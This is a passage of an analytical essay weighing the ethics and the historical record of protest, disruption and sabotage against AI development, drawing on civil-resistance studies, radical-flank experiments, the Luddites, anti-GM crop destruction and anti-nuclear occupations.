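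The critics could still press the hypothetical case in which a researcher is about to release a system that would certainly kill everyone, and a colleague in the room can stop him only by hurting him. Nearly everybody, including the critics, would say that she may hurt him. This judgement applies the ordinary ethics of self-defence, and it does not justify a petrol bomb attack on a private house.

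A more modest criticism is that talk of extinction may push unstable people to violence even if it doesn't justify any. Altman wrote after the fire that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", though he later said he regretted his choice of words in that passage. Others demanded that people stop promoting the idea that AI could end humanity. Yudkowsky replies that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, as his allies do, but that society can't stop people from discussing a danger because a madman might react to it. If the danger is real, silence about it could lead to far more deaths than discussing it would.

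Mowshowitz thinks people may say that superintelligence will kill everyone if they believe it, but he urges them to stop calling developers murderers or evil, even if they think it accurate. The distinction is sensible, and the theory of liability helps explain why it matters. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a forecast, and a listener who accepts it can conclude that there should be a treaty. Someone who calls a developer a mass murderer is claiming that a particular person is culpable, and murder is the standard example of a wrong that people may use force to prevent.

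### Lawful and private force

Yudkowsky does want governments to use force. He proposes a treaty under which the specialised chips for large AI systems would be kept in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. In a 2023 *Time* article, he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics have quoted this ever since as proof that he accepts violence and objects only when private individuals commit it.

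His answer is that lawful force, when it works well, is predictable and avoidable, because people can learn what the law forbids and not do it. It also comes from only a few sources, such as the city, the state and the national government, so people can keep track of the rules. He admits that laws can still be very unjust, but someone who knows that she can pay her taxes and be left alone is much better off than someone who has to guess which stranger might attack her. He wants Altman to live under a law that forbids him to build superintelligence, and to have no other violence to fear.

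Most people recognise this difference. They feel less threatened by a neighbour who campaigns for a ban than by one who praises arson.

Predictability can't be the whole difference, however. A private group could announce that it will attack anyone who breaks a clear rule, and keep its word. Its violence would be predictable and avoidable, but the group would still be running a protection racket. Yudkowsky's point about the short list explains part of the problem. If one group may enforce its own rule about AI, so may a group with the opposite rule, and one might threaten a hospital for using AI while the other threatens it for refusing to. A state can set one rule for everybody. It also ought to answer to the people it coerces, through elections and courts, which no private group does.

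The distinction depends on force coming from institutions that follow public rules, and not every government follows them. Some governments punish people at random, and one reader pointed out that in the English Civil War, Parliament fought for the established norms and the king broke them. The victims of such a government may well be entitled to resist. That does not entitle people to resort to violence when their government follows its own rules and has simply declined to ban AI.

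The airstrike is the hardest case for Yudkowsky because a missile that hits a data centre may kill the technicians inside, who are not obviously more liable than an engineer in San Francisco. If the country attacked had never signed the treaty, its people would also have had no say in the rule. He is also prepared to accept some risk of nuclear retaliation, which is an enormous risk to take over a danger many experts doubt. Governments can misjudge threats, as the United States and its allies did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons Iraq did not have.

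His best defence is that the strike would come only after a public agreement, clear warnings and failed diplomacy, and that the technicians could have left. It would also remove a danger that the rest of the world had already stopped creating, so it might achieve what a private attack cannot. These differences matter, but the governments must still show that the data centre is dangerous enough to justify the deaths. A sceptic who thinks the danger is imaginary has as much reason to oppose the strike as to oppose the arsonist, although she can vote against the government that plans it.

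## What protest, disruption and sabotage have achieved

Manson permits sabotage only if it has a reasonable chance of success, and people who block a road also need some reason to think it will help. Historians and social scientists know a fair amount about what marches, riots and revolutions achieve, but much less about sabotage and hardly anything about campaigns against AI.

### Violent and non-violent campaigns against governments

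The best-known evidence for non-violence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of the campaigns tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

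They explain the difference mainly by how many people take part and whether soldiers and officials stay loyal to the government. More people will join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a government finds it harder to justify shooting strikers. Soldiers and officials are also more willing to change sides if nobody is trying to kill them. Security forces defected on a large scale in 52% of the successful non-violent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones, although a further statistical test found no significant effect of non-violence on defections.

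The point about loyalty may apply to AI, since a company depends on its engineers much as a regime depends on its soldiers. Engineers can resign or speak out if they feel that protesters respect them, but will probably side with their employer if they fear an attack.

Critics doubt that the gap between the 53% and 26% success rates is real. Non-violent campaigns that fail early leave few records, as Stephan and Chenoweth concede. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought they had missed. Eleven were non-violent, and only three of those had succeeded. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), Dworschak reran the main analysis from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and found that adding a single failed non-violent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the result. The most detailed model in the book covers only 134 campaigns, and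 in it non-violence has no statistically significant effect of its own. This may be because the model holds the number of participants constant, which would hide part of the effect if non-violence works by attracting participants.

A second replication, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026), found that the book had misreported some results and that others were sensitive to modest changes in the model. Crabtree and Holbein conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that non-violent campaigns are substantially more effective, but they add that this is not evidence that non-violence backfires. Their paper therefore leaves the two-to-one advantage unsettled without showing that force works better.

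### Malm's objection, and the falling success rate

The founders of Extinction Rebellion based much of their strategy on Chenoweth and Stephan's book. One founder, Roger Hallam, imagined 1% to 3% of the population rising up and bringing down the regime within a week or two. Malm replies that toppling a dictator is a poor model for ending fossil fuels. A dictator can fall quickly because he withholds freedoms that nearly everybody wants, whereas fossil fuels power the whole economy and nobody could abolish them in two weeks.

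This objection is convincing, and the data set supports it, because Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement. It applies at least as well to AI. Protesters have won once a dictator flees, but if they get one company to stop training new models, its customers can go to a competitor.

Malm also argues that many of the successes called "non-violent" involved violence. During the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, crowds burned government buildings, and armed fighters helped defeat the last of the Shah's forces. In Egypt in 2011, crowds attacked at least a quarter of the country's police stations. Malm cites the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, who found unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, in most transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010.

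Researchers disagree about whether such violence helps. In the forum by Martin and colleagues, Alexei Anisin reports that mixing peaceful protest with unarmed violence seems to work best in large campaigns for regime change. Isak Svensson, another contributor, cites a study in which decentralised movements that took up violent means won only 6.8% of their conflicts. The two findings are compatible, since a mass movement with some rioters differs from a loose movement that turns violent. Neither is much evidence about the effects of a few people damaging machines in secret.

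More recent data are discouraging for every kind of campaign. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that fewer than 34% of non-violent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with as many as 65% in the 1990s. Only 8% of violent revolutions succeeded over the same period. According to the Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center, about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010.

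Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. The average campaign at its peak involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and organisers relied too much on social media and street marches and too little on strikes. More than half of the non-violent movements of the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades. Chenoweth thinks these fringes hurt the movements by giving governments an excuse to crack down on everybody. That is plausible, but government brutality might also cause both the violence and the movement's defeat.

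In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the link between mass protest and democratisation has been stable since 1900. They found that mass mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but had no detectable effect before or after. Differences in the movements' characteristics or in how much repression they faced do not explain the pattern. If this finding is right, the methods of 1989 may have worked only under the conditions of that period, and activists who copy them now may not get the same results.

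### Riots and votes in the 1960s

Most people who fear AI live in democracies and want new laws, so evidence about voters is more relevant to them than evidence about dictators. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected the news, public opinion and elections. According to a summary by the political science teaching site PoliSciData, non-violent protests were associated with a rise of 1.6 to 2.5% in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties, especially when police or vigilantes had attacked the protesters. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9% towards the Republicans, and may have won Richard Nixon that year's election.

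Riots might have broken out in places where white voters were already turning to the right, so Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the riots from that trend. Riots followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, but people are less likely to riot in the rain, and rain in April has no obvious connection with how people vote in November. Places where it rained that week can therefore serve as a rough comparison group. Wasow also found that both kinds of protest got attention, but news about non-violent protest focused on civil rights, while news about riots focused on crime and order.

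Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be careful about applying these results today, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. His own research with two colleagues found that local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, so riots don't always move voters to the right.

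Wasow's findings only partly rebut Malm's claim that the fear of unrest helped to pass the Civil Rights Act. Congress passed the Act in 1964, before most of the riots he studied. Politicians may also give in to a threat of unrest and then lose votes over it several years later. Such a victory would be much less useful to people who want a lasting ban on superintelligence, because they would need to keep winning elections.

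### How disruption can hurt one group and help another

Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence, because researchers randomly assign which protest each participant reads about. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff and the sociologist Robb Willer, reports six such experiments. Participants read about activists for causes such as animal rights who either protested moderately or did something more extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six, the extreme protest reduced support for the movement, and in five it also reduced support for the movement's cause. These effects depended little on people's earlier opinions. Participants seem to have thought the extreme acts immoral, and so sympathised and identified less with the activists.

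Two years later Willer and Feinberg published a study with the sociologist Brent Simpson that seems to show the opposite. In two experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and about another group in the same movement, whose description varied. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, which is called a positive radical flank effect. Radical demands did not have this effect.

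These results are consistent because they measure support for different groups. Suppose a voter reads that one anti-AI group has smashed a company's windows while another has collected signatures. She identifies less with the first group because she doesn't want to be like people who smash windows. The second group now looks sensible by comparison, so she identifies with it more easily, even though it hasn't changed.

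Moderates benefit from the contrast with radicals only if voters can tell the two groups apart. In the experiments, the researchers described each group separately, but many voters have never heard of either PauseAI or Stop AI. Some critics ignored such differences between groups after the fire at Sam Altman's house. If voters do the same, the moderates will share the blame.

Radicals also risk helping their opponents. In another experiment, published by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg in 2018, people who read that anti-racist protesters had attacked white nationalists became less supportive of the protesters and somewhat more supportive of the white nationalists. An AI company is a much more sympathetic victim than a group of white nationalists.

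All of these experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few paragraphs. No protest had made the participants late for work, and no company was spending money to change their minds. Political loyalties may also matter more outside the laboratory. In Martin and colleagues' forum, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham cites a study in which Americans' support for a tactic depended most on whether they shared the activists' party politics.

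### The motorway protests of Just Stop Oil

Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues tested the radical flank effect on a real protest. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have moved closer to Friends of the Earth.

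The increase is small, and the design can't show for certain what caused it. Everybody in Britain could hear about the protest, so there was no comparison group. People who were becoming more interested in the climate might also have noticed both organisations more. Liking Friends of the Earth is also not the same as supporting a particular law. The study is still useful evidence against the view that a very unpopular protest must reduce support for every group on the same side.

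Just Stop Oil's main demand was an end to new oil and gas licences. The Labour Party adopted that policy in 2023 and won the general election the next year. In 2025 the group announced that it would stop its disruptive protests, saying it had won. But Labour had other reasons for its policy, and its leaders had repeatedly condemned the group. In 2024 a judge sentenced five of the group's activists, including Hallam, to four or five years in prison for planning the M25 protests, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences.

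### Machine-breakers in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Most of them did not object to machinery as such. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire were angry with employers who used it to make shoddy goods and cut wages, while the cloth finishers of Yorkshire feared that it would replace them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who could not legally form a union used it to make wage cuts expensive for employers.

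In the short run, the Luddites won higher wages from some Nottinghamshire employers. In 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The new machines spread through Yorkshire anyway, and the cloth finishers' trade died out within a generation.

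Farm labourers did better in the Swing riots of 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines across southern England. The machines had taken away much of their winter work. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. They thought the riots were by far the most effective of the machine-breaking movements.

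One reason may be that threshing machines saved farmers little money, because labour was so cheap, and some farmers were glad to be rid of them. The Yorkshire mill owners stood to gain much more from their machines, and they fought back. If this explanation is right, sabotage works best against a technology that its owners hardly want. AI companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in their technology, so they are much more like the mill owners.

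### Modified crops in Europe

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is probably the most successful modern campaign against a technology. In 1996 most Europeans knew little about these crops. By the spring of 1999 major supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their products, and that June so many governments refused new approvals that the result was a moratorium lasting several years. In 2018 European farmers still grew only about 0.1 million hectares of modified crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

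Activists in several countries destroyed fields where companies and scientists were testing genetically modified crops. The number of new field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The destruction probably contributed to this decline by making trials more expensive. Guarding a single wheat trial in England later cost an extra £180,000. But companies also had less reason to run trials once supermarkets had rejected the crops.

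The sabotage deserves less credit for the moratorium. Mad cow disease had destroyed many people's trust in official assurances about food, and Green parties had joined several governments. Shoppers also got almost nothing from genetically modified crops, so they lost little by refusing them. Some peaceful groups were also very effective, especially those that pressured supermarkets. It's hard to say how the moratorium would have differed if nobody had sabotaged the fields.

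The crop destruction doesn't seem to have caused much backlash. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they had cut down part of a field of genetically modified maize. A public that already disliked the crops may have seen the activists as defending its food. Americans are also uneasy about AI, but many use it every day and would notice if it stopped working.

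Destroying trials can also destroy evidence. Between 1999 and 2003 the British government ran large trials to see how some genetically modified crops affected wildlife, and activists attacked several of the fields. Enough fields survived for the scientists to find that growing two of the crops, beet and oilseed rape, was worse for wildlife than growing ordinary varieties. This was some of the best evidence the critics ever got, though some of them had tried to stop the trials. Activists who disrupted safety tests at an AI company might also lose evidence that would support their case.

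### Occupations of nuclear sites

In February 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village in the south-west of West Germany. Police cleared them out two days later, but about 28,000 people came back that weekend, and some stayed for months. A court halted construction in March. Later court rulings conflicted, the state government shelved the project in 1983, and the station was never built.

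The occupation deserves much of the credit for this because it stopped the builders until a court could act. The farmers and winegrowers also had their neighbours' sympathy and a legal case that judges took seriously. Their success encouraged protests elsewhere in West Germany, and the Green party grew out of that movement. The party helped pass a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023, 48 years after the occupation.

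An American group called the Clamshell Alliance tried to copy Wyhl at Seabrook, New Hampshire. On 1 May 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the building site, and held many of them for nearly two weeks. The arrests made national news, but construction continued. The owners later cancelled one of the two planned reactors, and the main owner went bankrupt in 1988, but the other reactor opened in 1990 and still runs. Protesters and their lawyers caused some of the delay, which was expensive. But demand for electricity had also grown more slowly than utilities expected, interest rates had risen, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had led to stricter rules. American companies also cancelled dozens of reactors at sites that protesters had not occupied.

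A campaign may stop a technology without making people safer. In a 2019 paper, Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated that Germany replaced the reactors it closed after 2011 mainly with coal power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the phase-out can answer that it also removed the risk of a serious accident.

### A sabotage campaign that changed little

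The Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group formed in 1992, came closer to what Malm recommends than the anti-nuclear movement did. In *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?*, Vanderheiden (2005) reports that its attacks did an estimated $100 million of damage over about five years. The group told its members to protect life and claimed it had never injured anyone. Its most famous attack was a 1998 fire that did between $12 million and $26 million of damage at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, which was expanding into Canadian lynx habitat.

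The resort rebuilt and went ahead with the expansion. In 2001 the FBI named the group the country's leading domestic terrorist threat, even though other American extremists were killing people. Later that year Congress widened the legal definition of terrorism to cover many attacks on property. Vanderheiden thinks it is wrong to call such attacks terrorism, and he may well be right, but saboteurs still have to expect governments to treat them as terrorists.

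The group may have deterred some developers who never said so. Nobody has measured this, and doing so would be difficult because a company can give many reasons for dropping a plan.

### What is known about reactions to AI protest

Nobody seems to have published a survey of the same people before and after a blockade of an AI company, a hunger strike or the attacks of April 2026. General polls are no substitute. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Stanford report in which 52% of people worldwide, and 64% of Americans, said that AI products made them nervous. Stanford published the report three days after the fire at Altman's house, but the figures are from 2025, so they can't show how people reacted to the fire. Nearly two-thirds of Americans also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, so a campaign about jobs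 might find more support than one about extinction.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes a town of 12,000 people near St Louis where voters removed all the incumbents on the council after they approved a data centre. This is only one town, but opponents there can point to a definite result, and nobody can do that for the attacks.

The survey around the M25 protests would be fairly easy to repeat for AI protests. Researchers could ask a few thousand people about PauseAI, Stop AI and a ban on superintelligence before the next announced blockade, and ask them again afterwards. This would show whether people distinguish between the two groups, and whether support for a ban changes along with support for the more moderate PauseAI.

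### From public causes to a race

Researchers have measured very few sabotage campaigns. They can count marches and arrests, but saboteurs work in secret, companies hide their losses, and historians remember the campaigns that became famous. Most of the evidence that people cite for or against sabotage is about riots, guerrilla wars or blocked roads. The attacks on threshing machines and crop trials suggest that sabotage can sometimes slow a technology down, while those on the Yorkshire mills and the Vail resort suggest that it often fails. These cases are too few to establish a success rate.

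The other gap is that nearly all of these campaigns could succeed in one place without succeeding elsewhere. Black southerners gained the vote even though people elsewhere did not. The winegrowers of Wyhl kept a reactor out of their valley, although France went on building them across the Rhine. Europeans who feared genetically modified crops could keep them out of their fields while Americans planted them. If Yudkowsky is right that a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, a victory in one country would not protect anyone for long, unless that country was far enough ahead to control how fast the technology developed or could get other countries to adopt the ban.

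Robeyns notes that the climate movement faces two powers, the fossil fuel industry and the state, whereas earlier movements mostly faced one. AI protesters face several companies and several states, each afraid that the others will get ahead. Voters could still push a government to negotiate, as anti-nuclear movements tried to do during the Cold War, and a government that already wants a treaty may welcome their support. But pressure on one competitor can also help another, a problem that did not arise in the studies of elections, dictators and supermarkets.

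Time is also a problem for people who accept Paul Christiano's three-year horizon. The German anti-nuclear movement took almost half a century to succeed. The campaign against genetically modified crops won a moratorium in about three years, so a campaign can win quickly when the public is already suspicious and the product is easy to give up.
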